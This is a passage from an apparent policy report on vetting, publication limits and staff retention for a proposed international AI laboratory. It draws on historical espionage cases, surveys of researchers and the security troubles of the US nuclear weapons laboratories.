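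Canadian officials can read Canadian police, tax and court records, but they depend on other governments for information about the candidate's life elsewhere. Britain, a close ally, would probably help. India and Singapore might answer only some questions. A request to Beijing would produce little that the Canadians could trust, and Chinese intelligence would learn from it that the candidate was about to join a secret project.

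The investigators can fill some of the gap without Chinese help. They can find former colleagues who have left China, compare bank statements with tax returns, and question the candidate about those years. None of this would reveal a contact that the candidate had carefully hidden, so somebody has to decide how much unverified history the laboratory will tolerate. In the United States, Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, lets agencies give foreign employees with special expertise limited access to secrets, up to the level that the United States would release to the person's own government. But officials must be able to properly investigate the previous ten years of the person's life, so if the Canadian left Beijing three years ago, a careful American official could refuse access.

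The members would also disagree about what counts against a candidate. Cannabis is legal in Canada, but American adjudicators treat its use as a concern. A state that punishes homosexuality might refuse a gay researcher whom every other member would accept. American agencies look for loyalty to the United States and freedom from "conflicting allegiances to other countries", a test that no foreign candidate could pass as written. The founders would have to agree on a new one, perhaps loyalty to the laboratory's rules.

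### Mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, the candidate's home state grants the clearance and every other member accepts it, so the candidate fills in one form and waits once. Recognition can be quick. Within the US Department of War, accepting a clearance that someone already holds takes up to two days.

But the department applies one set of rules to its own people, and recognition of clearances is less certain elsewhere in the American government. The intelligence agencies warn applicants that an existing clearance may not shorten the process, and ClearanceJobs reports that an unresolved question from continuous vetting can stop a cleared contractor from joining a new programme. If agencies of one government re-examine each other's staff, a dozen governments would be tempted to re-examine each other's staff too.

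Member governments would have good reason not to rely on one another's clearances. A hostile intelligence service could study how each member vets people and recruit someone from the state with the weakest checks. Mutual recognition would also fail to protect members from one another, because a government that wanted to place its own intelligence officer in the laboratory could clear that officer itself.

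### A common vetting office

A common office would employ investigators from all the members and judge every candidate by the same standard. The founders would have to settle the arguments about cannabis and allegiance only once. A member would also find it harder to get its own agent cleared, since officials from other states would read the file.

An international vetting office would have difficulty getting information because it would have no police force or secret archive and would have to ask national security services for what they know. Those services might hold back anything that could expose an informant or an intercepted message, particularly if officials from a rival state worked in the office. NATO members have shared secrets since 1949 and still vet their own nationals, which suggests that even close allies are reluctant to hand over vetting.

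Members could have the office investigate candidates but keep the decision for themselves. Britain has a similar arrangement, in which UKSV investigates and advises but the employing department decides, as Jarvis (2026) told Parliament in *Senior Civil Servants*. An employer eager to fill a post may ignore the advice, however. *Public Appointments* (Jarvis, 2026) describes a review of Developed Vetting that the prime minister ordered in April 2026. The review, led by Sir Adrian Fulford, includes cases in which departments may have overruled UKSV.

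Belfield's partnership would have American agencies do the vetting. They have the archives and investigators that a new international office would lack, but they know more about Americans than about foreigners. The allies would also have to give the United States intimate details about their best scientists and accept its decision when it refused to clear one.

### Separate clearance by every member

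Under the strictest design, each member government conducts its own investigation and a candidate needs every clearance. Suppose each investigation takes 146 days. If five governments work one after another, the candidate waits 730 days, or two years, and a laboratory that recruited 100 people a year would have 200 of them waiting at any time. With ten governments, the wait would be four years.

Governments could investigate at the same time, but the candidate would still wait for the slowest. Official American figures have usually left out the slowest tenth of cases. If delays were independent, the chance that at least one government would put a given candidate in its slowest tenth would be 41 per cent with five governments and 65 per cent (1 − 0.9^10) with ten, so with ten governments most candidates would face a delay that is rare in a national system.

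Refusals build up in the same way. If each government refuses a share r of candidates, independently of the others, the share refused by at least one of n governments is 1 − (1 − r)^n. The table uses three possible values of r, the highest of which is the CIA's refusal rate from 2015.

| Refused by each government | Refused by at least one of 5 | Refused by at least one of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 18% |
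| 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 8.5% | 36% | 59% |

The governments would not judge independently, because they would see many of the same debts and convictions. All of them would be slow to clear a candidate with a difficult history. If each of the ten refused 5 per cent of candidates, and they all refused the same people, the overall refusal rate would also be 5 per cent. The actual rate would lie between 5 and 40 per cent, and would be nearer 40 if members used their decisions to keep out one another's nationals.

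Repeated investigation can detect more spies. If each government has an even chance of detecting a spy, and each has different information, two of them together detect 75 per cent and five detect 97 per cent. The gain is smaller if the services read the same form and telephone the same referees, because they will mostly make the same mistakes.

If only the home state investigates but each of the other nine members may veto the candidate, the candidate waits far less but still faces ten possible refusals. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, offers a precedent for limiting the delay. A state may reject an inspector the agency proposes, but the standard safeguards agreement gives it 30 days to reply. The later Additional Protocol gives it three months, after which silence counts as consent. A joint laboratory with a 30-day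 limit could decide in about 176 days, compared with 730 days for five investigations in sequence. It could also require members to give reasons for a veto or allow a majority to overrule one, but a state that believed a candidate was a spy would be unlikely to accept being outvoted.

### Klaus Fuchs and the British mission

Britain and the United States agreed in August 1943 to pool their work on the atomic bomb, and the first members of a British mission reached Los Alamos that December. They could move so fast because General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, accepted Britain's assurance that it had vetted its scientists and did not have them investigated again. Britain also made Otto Frisch, an Austrian-born physicist, a citizen within days so that he could go.

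The mission also included Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had belonged to the German Communist Party and fled the Nazis in 1933. Fuchs had been passing secrets to Soviet intelligence since 1941. He worked on the theory of the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos from August 1944 and gave the Soviet Union a detailed account of the bomb's design.

MI5, the British security service, had known of a 1934 report from the German consulate in Bristol that Fuchs was a communist. Officials gave it little weight because the Nazis called many of their opponents communists. The report was true, but the government with the best records on Fuchs was an enemy that British officials distrusted.

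Mutual recognition of clearances let Fuchs into the American laboratory after Britain had mistakenly cleared him, but a separate American investigation might well have cleared him too. In 1943 neither British nor American investigators could search German police files, and the Americans also cleared Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, two Americans who spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos. A second investigation would certainly have delayed the mission, with perhaps a modest chance of catching Fuchs.

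Klaus Fuchs, who had joined the Manhattan Project as part of the British mission, confessed in January 1950 to spying for the Soviet Union. Britain was then trying to regain the nuclear cooperation that Congress had cut off in 1946. The case helped to end those talks, and full cooperation resumed only in 1958. Britain also adopted stricter vetting, partly under American pressure. If members of a joint AI laboratory accepted each other's clearances and one country's vetting failed, the others could similarly suspend access for all of that country's staff.

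### A. Q. Khan and Urenco

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop gas centrifuges together. These machines enrich uranium for power stations, and can also do so for bombs. Each government vetted people on its own territory, while the partners' company, Urenco, combined their technology.

In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. Dutch officials approved him for limited access only, but within days he had visited the enrichment plant at Almelo. In late 1974 he spent 16 days there translating secret German centrifuge designs. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with what he had learned, led the country's enrichment programme, and later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

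West Germany lost its designs through Khan, whom another government had approved to work at FDO, a subcontractor that West Germany did not supervise. A West German veto over FDO's recruits might have kept him out, since a cautious official could have objected to his nationality. A deeper investigation in 1972 would probably have found no espionage, because Khan seems to have offered his services to Pakistan's government only in 1974, after India tested a nuclear device. By then he had access to much more than he was approved for, because colleagues found him useful. Vetting every recruit three times at the start would have lengthened the wait for all of them without stopping Khan's access from growing. Enforcing the original limit on his access would have kept him away from the German designs.

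### The F-35 and AUKUS

Even between allies, a clearance may do little to give someone access to another country's technology. Eight countries joined the United States in developing the F-35 fighter, and they had their own cleared officials and engineers, but the United States still kept the aircraft's central software code from all of them. Britain threatened to leave in 2006 unless it received enough technology to operate its aircraft independently, and the two governments settled the dispute that December. The United States was deciding what to release to Britain as a country, and no individual's clearance could change that decision.

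AUKUS, the defence partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021, met a similar delay. Three years passed before the United States let approved organisations in the other two countries receive many military technologies without a licence, and the exemption still excluded a list of sensitive items. These countries had shared intelligence since the 1940s, so a joint laboratory whose members know each other less well should expect slower agreement.

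Neither programme had a well-known vetting failure comparable to Fuchs. The F-35 programme lost information largely through hacking. More clearances would not have stopped, for example, the hackers who in 2016 copied about 30 gigabytes of data, including restricted but unclassified material on the aircraft, from a small Australian subcontractor.

### What AI can shorten

In June 2026, DCSA said that AI was taking background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The claim covers parts of the work, not a whole clearance. An official described software that makes "little tiny decisions" and passes them up to a person, and DCSA's plan for the next two years leaves every decision about trust to people.

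A separate system called eVetting decides simple cases using fixed rules approved by senior officials. The Performance Accountability Council reports that eVetting lets some people in less sensitive posts start work more than 20 days sooner. Few candidates for a joint laboratory would have simple cases.

According to the industry figures, an applicant now waits 243 days, 97 of them for the investigation. Even if AI cut the investigation to nothing, initiation and adjudication would still take 146 days. New work can also use up the time saved. DCSA's backlog of investigations grew by about a fifth between April and June, partly because automated checks on people who already hold clearances produced more questions for investigators to follow up.

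Vetting mistakes are a particular worry for AI researchers, who often have Chinese co-authors. The Pentagon plans to use AI to examine the China ties of professors it funds, after a watchdog criticised it for having too few staff to do so. Experts told Sternstein (2026), in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*, that the software might misunderstand research partnerships, and so miss real espionage, unless people made the final judgement. Machine lie detection has even weaker support. Sternstein (2026), in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, reports critics saying that judging trustworthiness from voices or faces lacks scientific backing and would compound errors.

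For the Canadian candidate, software could compare ten years of papers, addresses and public profiles in minutes, and translate those in Chinese. It could not get the Chinese government to release a police file, or another member government to accept Canada's assessment.

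## Publication bans and researchers' willingness to join

A researcher who could get a clearance may still not want the job. A publication ban is one likely reason, because papers are the main public record of what a scientist has done. Economists have asked how much extra pay would make up for losing that record. The amount ranges from nothing for some scientists to more than any realistic salary for others.

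### Why researchers want to publish

Credit for a discovery normally goes to whoever publishes it first. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (1999) writes that this credit brings citations, a reputation among colleagues, posts at prestigious institutions and money for further work. A scientist whose employer keeps a discovery secret gets none of this from outsiders. If someone else later publishes the same discovery, that person gets the credit.

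Publishing also helps researchers get jobs. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compares authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Publication raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. Someone who left a joint laboratory after five years under a full ban would have no papers from that time, and former colleagues could not describe the work in a reference.

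*The Price of Silence*, an early study of life scientists by Sauermann and Roach, suggests that what an employer can offer in place of publication depends on why a scientist wants to publish. A scientist who wants recognition might accept patents, which also name the inventor. One who publishes to get a better job may accept low pay for a while and then ask for more or leave. Some scientists mainly want to add to public knowledge, and for them patents are a poor substitute.

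### Biologists with several job offers

Firms that allow publishing tend to employ more capable scientists, who would earn more at any firm. Comparing salaries at these firms with salaries at firms that don't allow publishing is therefore a misleading way to estimate the monetary value scientists place on publishing.

A salary survey can hide the pay that researchers give up to publish. Suppose a strong candidate is offered $80,000 by a firm that allows papers and $100,000 by one that forbids them, while a weaker candidate is offered $56,000 and $70,000 by the same firms. Each would earn 25 per cent more at the firm that forbids papers. If the strong candidate joins the firm that allows papers and the weaker one joins the other, a survey would find salaries of $80,000 at the first firm and $70,000 at the second, so publishing would appear to come with higher pay.

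Stern compared job offers made to the same person, so differences in ability could not explain differences between the offers. Between June 1998 and June 1999, 107 biologists, most of them finishing postdoctoral posts, gave details of 223 job offers. Stern kept the 66 people who had more than one research offer, with 166 offers in total. On average, firms that allowed publishing paid 25 per cent less. The result held when Stern left out university jobs, but it depended on comparing each person's offers with one another.

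Stern describes the 25 per cent in one place as a discount at firms that allow papers and in another as a premium at firms that forbid them. If a job with papers pays $60,000, roughly the average offer in the sample, the secret job would pay $80,000 on the first reading and $75,000 on the second. The second reading is equivalent to a 20 per cent discount, which is the figure that Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026) gives for research jobs in industry.

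More than nine in ten offers in the sample also allowed publishing, so the estimate rests on perhaps a dozen that did not. But the pay gap may understate how much scientists value publishing. Stern notes that firms can gain from taking part in open science and may share that gain with their researchers as higher wages, which would narrow the gap.

A joint laboratory could afford a 25 per cent premium if the figure applied to AI researchers. For 500 researchers who would otherwise earn $400,000 each, the premium would cost $50 million a year, which is little for a project whose computers would cost billions. But the figure is an average, and some researchers would refuse at that price, possibly including some the laboratory badly wanted.

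### What PhD candidates say they would accept

In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for work, to study the full range of their preferences about publishing. Among those most likely to go into industrial research, over a third would give up publishing without extra pay, while others would refuse to give it up for virtually any amount of money.

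Candidates who cared about recognition from their peers or about contributing to society asked for a larger pay premium to give up publishing, and those who cared about money asked for a smaller one. Candidates who rated their own ability highly or had trained at top institutions also asked for a larger premium. This second group was more expensive to hire even when they could publish, so a laboratory could not expect to hire them cheaply by allowing papers.

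In the earlier study, Sauermann and Roach argued that a secretive firm can avoid paying a large premium by hiring scientists who care little about publishing, some of whom seem to regard it as a burden. But those scientists are, on average, less able. A joint laboratory could fill its posts from the willing third and conclude that the ban had not hurt its hiring, because it would never meet the people who had stayed away.

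Both surveys relied on stated preferences. In the earlier one, 1,400 junior life scientists named the lowest salary they would accept from firms that differed in their publishing rules but were otherwise alike. Unlike a secretive firm's salary records, this method covers people who would never apply there. It also separates the effect of publishing rules from the other differences between real jobs.

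The students had nothing at stake when they answered. One who said that no salary would be enough might still accept a real offer when they needed the money, and one who agreed to give up publishing for no extra pay might never have had a paper blocked. Self-rated ability is also a doubtful measure, although the similar result for graduates of top institutions makes it more believable. The students were also thinking of jobs in industry, where revealing a secret usually risks dismissal or a lawsuit. MAGIC's staff would risk prison and could not join a similar project after leaving, so they might well ask for more money.

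### What AI researchers think about openness

AI researchers have long expected to share their methods. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 people with papers at two leading machine learning conferences in the autumn of 2019. Of those asked, 84 per cent said that researchers must share a high-level description of their methods every time, while only 22 per cent said the same of the trained model. Researchers in industry and in universities gave similar answers. These expectations are awkward for a joint laboratory, which would need to hide its methods as well as its model weights.

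In the same survey, 59 per cent agreed that research institutions should practise "pre-publication review", meaning a serious discussion of the ethical implications before publishing. Such a review would not let a security officer forbid the paper, so the result is weak evidence that researchers would accept official approval of their texts.

These are opinions about how the field should behave, and they date from before ChatGPT. In 2023 OpenAI published a report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, design and training data, and many people who would probably have objected in 2019 have since worked under similar secrecy. No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked AI researchers what they would want in return for giving up publication. The closest recent survey, *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), is about how openly conferences should review papers.

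### Attitudes to defence work

The laboratory's purpose may matter more to candidates than its publishing rules. For the CSET study *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) asked AI professionals at American companies about projects funded by the Department of Defense. About 38 per cent felt positive about such work, nearly 40 per cent were neutral and fewer than a quarter were negative. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares these results with a second survey and reports that most technology workers in both were willing to work on defence projects.

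The most common objection was discomfort about how the military would use the work. Respondents also chose paperwork, clearance requirements, poor funding and limits on publishing from a list of drawbacks. Those who already liked the idea of defence work were more likely to object to the clearance requirements. Only one of the 17 respondents with a negative view (6 per cent) chose them. These numbers are very small, but the pattern makes sense because people who would never work for the Pentagon have no reason to worry about its clearance requirements. Security rules may therefore put off mainly the people whom a secret laboratory has a chance of hiring.

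Aiken and colleagues also asked survey respondents about an imaginary contract and varied its purpose. They found that 86 per cent were willing to work on a project to help predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, compared with 42 per cent for one to give American soldiers augmented reality headsets for combat. These percentages are rough, because each version went to about 20 or 25 people and only 4 per cent of those invited to the survey replied, but the difference between them is large.

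Evidence on trust supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers to rate, from 0 to 3, how much they trusted various organisations to act in the public interest. Intergovernmental research organisations averaged above 2, while the US military averaged 0.73 among researchers who worked in the United States. A joint laboratory might therefore attract more candidates if it resembled CERN than if it resembled a weapons programme. MAGIC would have an international owner and a safety mission, but its patrols and prison terms could make it seem less like CERN to candidates.

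Researchers threaten to resign more readily than they resign. In 2019, 31 per cent of respondents to Zhang and colleagues' survey said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its technology. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that multiple employees publicly said they had resigned over the deal, but gives no total. Nothing suggests that close to 31 per cent of Google's researchers left.

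### AI companies already keep their methods secret

The main objection to this evidence is that the leading AI companies hide their most valuable methods and have little trouble hiring. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to follow 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 of them for each one it lost, and OpenAI hired 5.7. Since 2022 Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152 per cent a year, and OpenAI's by about 97 per cent.

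Many AI researchers had accepted publishing less in order to work in industry even before those companies grew large. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to American employment records. They compared people who left universities for industry with similar people who moved between universities. Three years after the move, those in industry wrote about 65 per cent fewer papers a year and earned 63 per cent more than the comparison would predict.

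The 63 per cent gain in pay does not measure how much researchers must be paid to give up publishing. A job in industry may also bring better computers and different work, and some people may be glad to stop writing papers. In the same comparison, scientists across all fields gained only 23 per cent by moving to industry, and the larger gain in AI probably reflects companies' strong demand for AI skills. Still, the study shows that a great many researchers will take a job in which they publish much less.

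At the top, industry pay has moved even further from university pay. In 2021 the best-paid 1 per cent of AI researchers in industry earned about $1.9 million a year, compared with $392,000 in universities, both in 2015 dollars. The essay on Schneier on Security repeats a report that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years. A 25 per cent premium for secrecy is small next to these sums. A joint laboratory owned by states would have no shares to offer and might have to follow public pay scales, so it could lose candidates over pay before they considered its publication rules.

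The companies' success also does not show that researchers would accept a full ban, because the companies allow some papers. In *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Ahmed studied 200 million job advertisements and 1.1 million publications from the American AI industry. Firms published more when they were trying to recruit, mostly in the fields where they wanted staff, but they chose work with less commercial value, which gave rivals less to use. They seem to believe that papers help to attract people.

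Company secrecy is also milder in other ways. A researcher at OpenAI can usually name the employer, point to a product that millions of people use and later take the experience to another company. MAGIC's non-compete clauses would forbid that move to another company. Its models might also stay inside the laboratory, leaving the public no product by which to judge the staff.

### Apple's change of policy in 2016

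Apple's policy was close to a full ban until late 2016. Its AI researchers published almost nothing, and many academics thought this made it harder for the company to hire. That autumn Apple recruited Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, to direct its AI research. In December he told an audience at NeurIPS, then called NIPS, that Apple's researchers could now publish. Within weeks the company published its first paper, on making computer-generated images realistic enough to train other software.

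Apple was richer than almost any other employer and more secretive than most, so its decision to let researchers publish suggests that high pay had not been enough to attract the ones it wanted. The company later recruited senior AI staff from Google, including John Giannandrea in 2018, but it was also offering high salaries and a chance to put software on a billion devices, so it is unclear how many more people it hired because of the decision. Apple kept its product plans secret throughout, and publishing a few papers on general techniques apparently helped recruitment more than the lost secrets hurt the company.

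### DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI tighten their rules

Google DeepMind made the opposite change, after years of drawing researchers with open publication and famous projects such as the Go program AlphaGo. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) adds that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher doubted that DeepMind would now release the research behind the transformer, the model design that Google published in 2017 and most language models still use.

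DeepMind's position in the job market has since weakened. Nolan reports that in the second quarter of 2023 it hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one it lost, but in the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two for each one lost. Its share of such hires by the ten companies in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, links the decline to the tighter rules.

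Over the same period, rivals made large cash offers, and OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares before a stock market listing. Staff told Nolan about low morale and pressure to build products. DeepMind also moved to other projects most of the researchers who wrote its prize-winning AlphaFold paper on predicting the shapes of proteins. A researcher who resigned that year might have left for any of these reasons, and Zeki's figures cannot separate them.

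The embargo applied only to generative AI, which might have helped to isolate its effect. Specialists in language models and related systems made up 19.2 per cent of those who left DeepMind in the past year and 15.6 per cent of those who joined. But DeepMind was hiring about twice as many people as it lost, so for every 100 departures it would have lost about 19 of these specialists and gained about 31. Their number therefore probably rose even though their share of the staff fell. Rivals were also competing hardest for these specialists, regardless of the embargo.

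A quarter of those who left went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI, none of which publishes everything it learns about training its best models. Someone who moved between such companies to train larger models was probably not looking for freedom to publish.

Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack and defend AI systems, left DeepMind over limits on publication. After seven years at Google, Carlini wrote that getting papers approved had become so hard that the most important work was no longer possible. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explains choosing Anthropic because the company, though it keeps its training methods to itself, treats safety and security research as something to share. Permission to publish in one field was enough for Carlini, even at a company that was secretive about the rest, but Carlini admits to having received assurances that other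 recruits might not get.

In 2025, Meta also began requiring its Fundamental AI Research laboratory (FAIR) to submit papers to an extra check before publication. The Information reported that the change upset some staff and that Yann LeCun, the laboratory's co-founder, talked in September of resigning as its chief scientist. He then left to start a company. The publication rule may have hastened his departure, but The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* gives other reasons too, including Meta's treatment of its AI teams and the appointment of a much younger boss with no research experience.

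Meta built a new AI group by offering very high pay. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reports that the group released Muse Spark in April 2026 and that Meta keeps the model's design and code private. Meta had given its earlier models away. This suggests that high pay can attract people to work on a closed model, though Meta was also losing researchers who valued FAIR's openness.

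At OpenAI, the disputes were about studies of AI's effects. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, which summarises a WIRED article, reports that at least two employees left after the company became more guarded about negative findings on subjects such as job losses. One was the economist Tom Cunningham, who joined METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research, had made a similar complaint about publishing when he left in October 2024, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

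The people known to have left over publishing worked mostly on security, economics and policy. Those who train the largest models seem to have accepted secrecy, or at least have not said publicly that they left because of it. MAGIC would need both groups, since its task is to make advanced models safe. It might recruit engineers to train the models more easily than researchers who could find what was wrong with them.

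Researchers may also resent publication limits more when the limits are imposed after they join. Many DeepMind researchers had joined an open laboratory and then saw the rules change. A joint laboratory that stated its rules from the start would avoid that kind of resentment among new recruits. Belfield's partnership would still face some of it, because in its later phase it would absorb private projects whose staff had joined under looser rules.

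### How the losses combine

A simple calculation puts the publication ban alongside the nationality rule and the wait for a clearance:

hires = applicants × eligible share × willing share × pass rate × share still available after the wait

As an illustration, suppose 1,000 applicants would want the job if it had no security rules. If 60 per cent have an acceptable nationality, 70 per cent of those accept the publication ban, and 95 per cent of those pass the vetting, 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.95 = 399 people are left before accounting for the wait. If the wait is eight months, about the current wait for employees of American defence contractors, and 10 per cent of those still waiting take another job each month, 0.9^8, or 43 per cent, remain and the laboratory hires 172.

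The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Hires |
|---|---|
| All as above | 172 |
| Everyone passes the vetting | 181 |
| Everyone accepts the publication ban | 245 |
| Every nationality is eligible | 286 |
| The wait is two months | 323 |
| Only 2% leave each month, because rival frontier employers are closed | 339 |

With these numbers, cutting the wait to two months would bring in twice as many extra recruits as persuading everyone to accept the ban. The result depends heavily on the assumed monthly loss of 10 per cent, which nobody has measured for AI researchers. A monthly loss of 2 per cent is more plausible for MAGIC, whose rivals would be closed, while 10 per cent is more plausible for the early phase of Belfield's partnership.

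The shares affect one another, but the formula treats them as independent. Multiplying them overstates the loss in two cases. A nationality rule removes many of the people with complicated foreign ties, so those who remain are more likely to pass the vetting and may pass it faster. A candidate who accepts the publication ban may have few other offers and so be more willing to wait. Multiplying the shares understates the loss in a third case, because someone who hears that the wait is eight months may never apply.

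An average wait can also be misleading. If half the candidates wait two months and the other half wait 14, the average is still eight months. The laboratory then keeps 81 per cent of the first half and 23 per cent of the second, so it hires 207 people instead of 172. But most of those hired would be candidates with simple histories and few years abroad, because they would be in the half with the shorter wait.

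The number of hires also doesn't show how good they are. If 100 of the 1,000 applicants were outstanding and behaved like everyone else, the laboratory would hire 17 of them. Sauermann and Roach's results suggest that outstanding applicants would be less willing to give up publishing, and they would probably receive other offers sooner. If only half accept the ban and 20 per cent drop out each month, the laboratory hires five. Its total falls by only 8 per cent, from 172 to 159, but it loses more than two-thirds of the outstanding applicants it would otherwise have hired.

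Cutting the wait from eight months to two would raise the number of outstanding recruits from five to 18. Closing rival employers would raise it to 24, even with the eight-month wait, if only 2 per cent of candidates then dropped out each month. Neither change would bring in the half who had refused the publication ban, unless they changed their minds because there was no other frontier work.

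## Monitoring and suspicion of staff: the weapons laboratories' experience

A laboratory also has to keep the people it hires, and its security rules still apply after they arrive. Staff may have to report friendships with foreigners, take polygraph tests, open their bags for inspection and stop work when something goes missing. They can lose their access, and with it their job, if they make a mistake. Officials may also suspect staff they associate with a hostile state, even if those staff have made no mistakes.

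Resignations do more damage when replacing people takes a long time. Suppose a joint laboratory has 500 research posts and needs eight months to fill each vacancy. About 17 posts would be empty at any time if 5 per cent of its researchers left each year, and 50 if 15 per cent left.

The longest record of monitoring scientists in this way comes from the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California. The Department of Energy owns them and contractors run them. Between 1999 and 2005 they went through a suspected spy case, a loss of secret data, a large expansion of polygraph testing and a long shutdown. The official reviews describe the damage to morale at length but give few figures on how many people left.

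### The Wen Ho Lee case

In March 1999 Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American scientist who worked on weapons codes. Officials suspected him of giving China the design of a warhead. They never proved it, but they found that he had copied secret codes onto an unsecured computer system and portable tapes. Prosecutors brought 59 charges, none of them for espionage, and Lee spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one charge of mishandling secret information, and prosecutors dropped the others. The judge apologised to him for the government's conduct.

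Lee had broken an important rule, but many colleagues concluded that officials had singled him out because of his ethnicity. Chinese staff at Los Alamos said security investigators were targeting them for the same reason, according to Government Executive's *Report highlights possible discrimination at weapons labs* (2002). Two academic associations urged Asian American scientists not to apply to the laboratories, and in July 2000 The New York Times reported that many were staying away.

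GAO examined personnel records from fiscal 1998 to 2000 and found that the three laboratories paid women and minorities less than white men and promoted them less often. These differences are weak evidence about the Lee case because they cover a period that began before Lee's dismissal, concern pay and promotion rather than investigations, and can have causes other than discrimination.

Los Alamos could not easily replace the foreign scientists it was alienating. One job advertisement drew 24 applicants, none of them American citizens, according to the laboratory's *Report on Foreign National Involvement* (2001). A later paper from the laboratory counted 459 foreign nationals in technical posts, all on unclassified work. The laboratory still employed many foreign scientists after the Lee case, but this figure cannot show whether it would have employed more had the case not happened.

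### The missing hard drives

On 7 May 2000, while Lee was in jail, staff at Los Alamos noticed that two computer hard drives were missing from a vault. Each was about the size of a pack of cards and held sensitive nuclear weapons data for an emergency team that disarms nuclear devices. The laboratory's managers heard about the loss only on 1 June. On 16 June the drives turned up behind a photocopier, inside the secure area but outside the vault.

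The energy secretary asked Howard Baker, a former Republican senator, and Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman, to review the incident. Baker and Hamilton (2000) concluded in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* that the incident, the Lee case and a recent forest fire had together "devastated morale and productivity". FBI agents had moved into the offices, and prosecutors were questioning staff before a grand jury. Some scientists had taken second mortgages to pay lawyers.

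New rules also interfered with ordinary work. Some staff could not run the programs they needed because a run took longer than the time between bathroom breaks. The rules changed often and sometimes differed between groups, and officials rarely consulted the people who had to follow them.

One employee told the reviewers that the emphasis on punishment had driven away half of the laboratory's computing scientists in three years. Baker and Hamilton reproduced this remark without checking it. If punishment did cause such a loss, this would be the most alarming figure in the record for an AI laboratory. The Christian Science Monitor's *At labs, tighter security poses security threat* (2000) also describes "a real exodus" from the main computer science group, but attributes it to better-paid offers from private companies. This was the height of the dot-com boom, when programmers were also leaving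 public employers that had no security rules. The article adds that more people were turning down jobs across the laboratory, but better-paid offers could also explain that increase.

Baker and Hamilton's evidence on morale is similarly limited. On 8 August they held two discussions at Los Alamos with members of the groups under investigation, the weapons design division and the emergency team. Those scientists had the most reason to be angry, and the reviewers thought the effect was strongest there. Their report includes no count of applications, resignations or completed projects, so it cannot show how much productivity fell.

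The interviews are better evidence of how punishment can weaken security. A few years earlier, officials had encouraged staff to report their own security mistakes. Reports rose, and according to one scientist the officials then "started coming after us". Another scientist had decided to stop talking to security staff altogether. Baker and Hamilton recommended ending the "zero tolerance" policy, because people who expect prosecution for a lost disk will hide the loss. A joint laboratory that threatened its researchers with prison, as MAGIC would, could expect them to hide accidental leaks too, unless it treated honest mistakes differently from deliberate disclosure.

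The Commission on Science and Security then carried out a larger review and reported in May 2002. Its 19 members came from science, defence, intelligence and law enforcement. Its chair, John Hamre, had been deputy defence secretary and was not hostile to security. In *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Hamre writes that the department's new measures had lowered morale, most of all at the weapons laboratories, and had also spread to laboratories that did no secret work. Scientists thought security officers cared more about proving compliance than about protecting secrets, and the officers thought scientists did not take the threat seriously.

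The energy secretary had asked the Commission on Science and Security to reject the idea that more security must mean worse science and to look for ways to have both, which makes the commission's criticism more credible. But its main evidence was again interviews and visits. One of the few figures in Hamre's account counts against the criticism: foreign students rose from 16 to 19 per cent of staff at the department's unclassified laboratories between 1996 and 2000. Most of that period came before the new measures, so the increase does not show that they were harmless.

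### What polygraph tests would do to loyal staff

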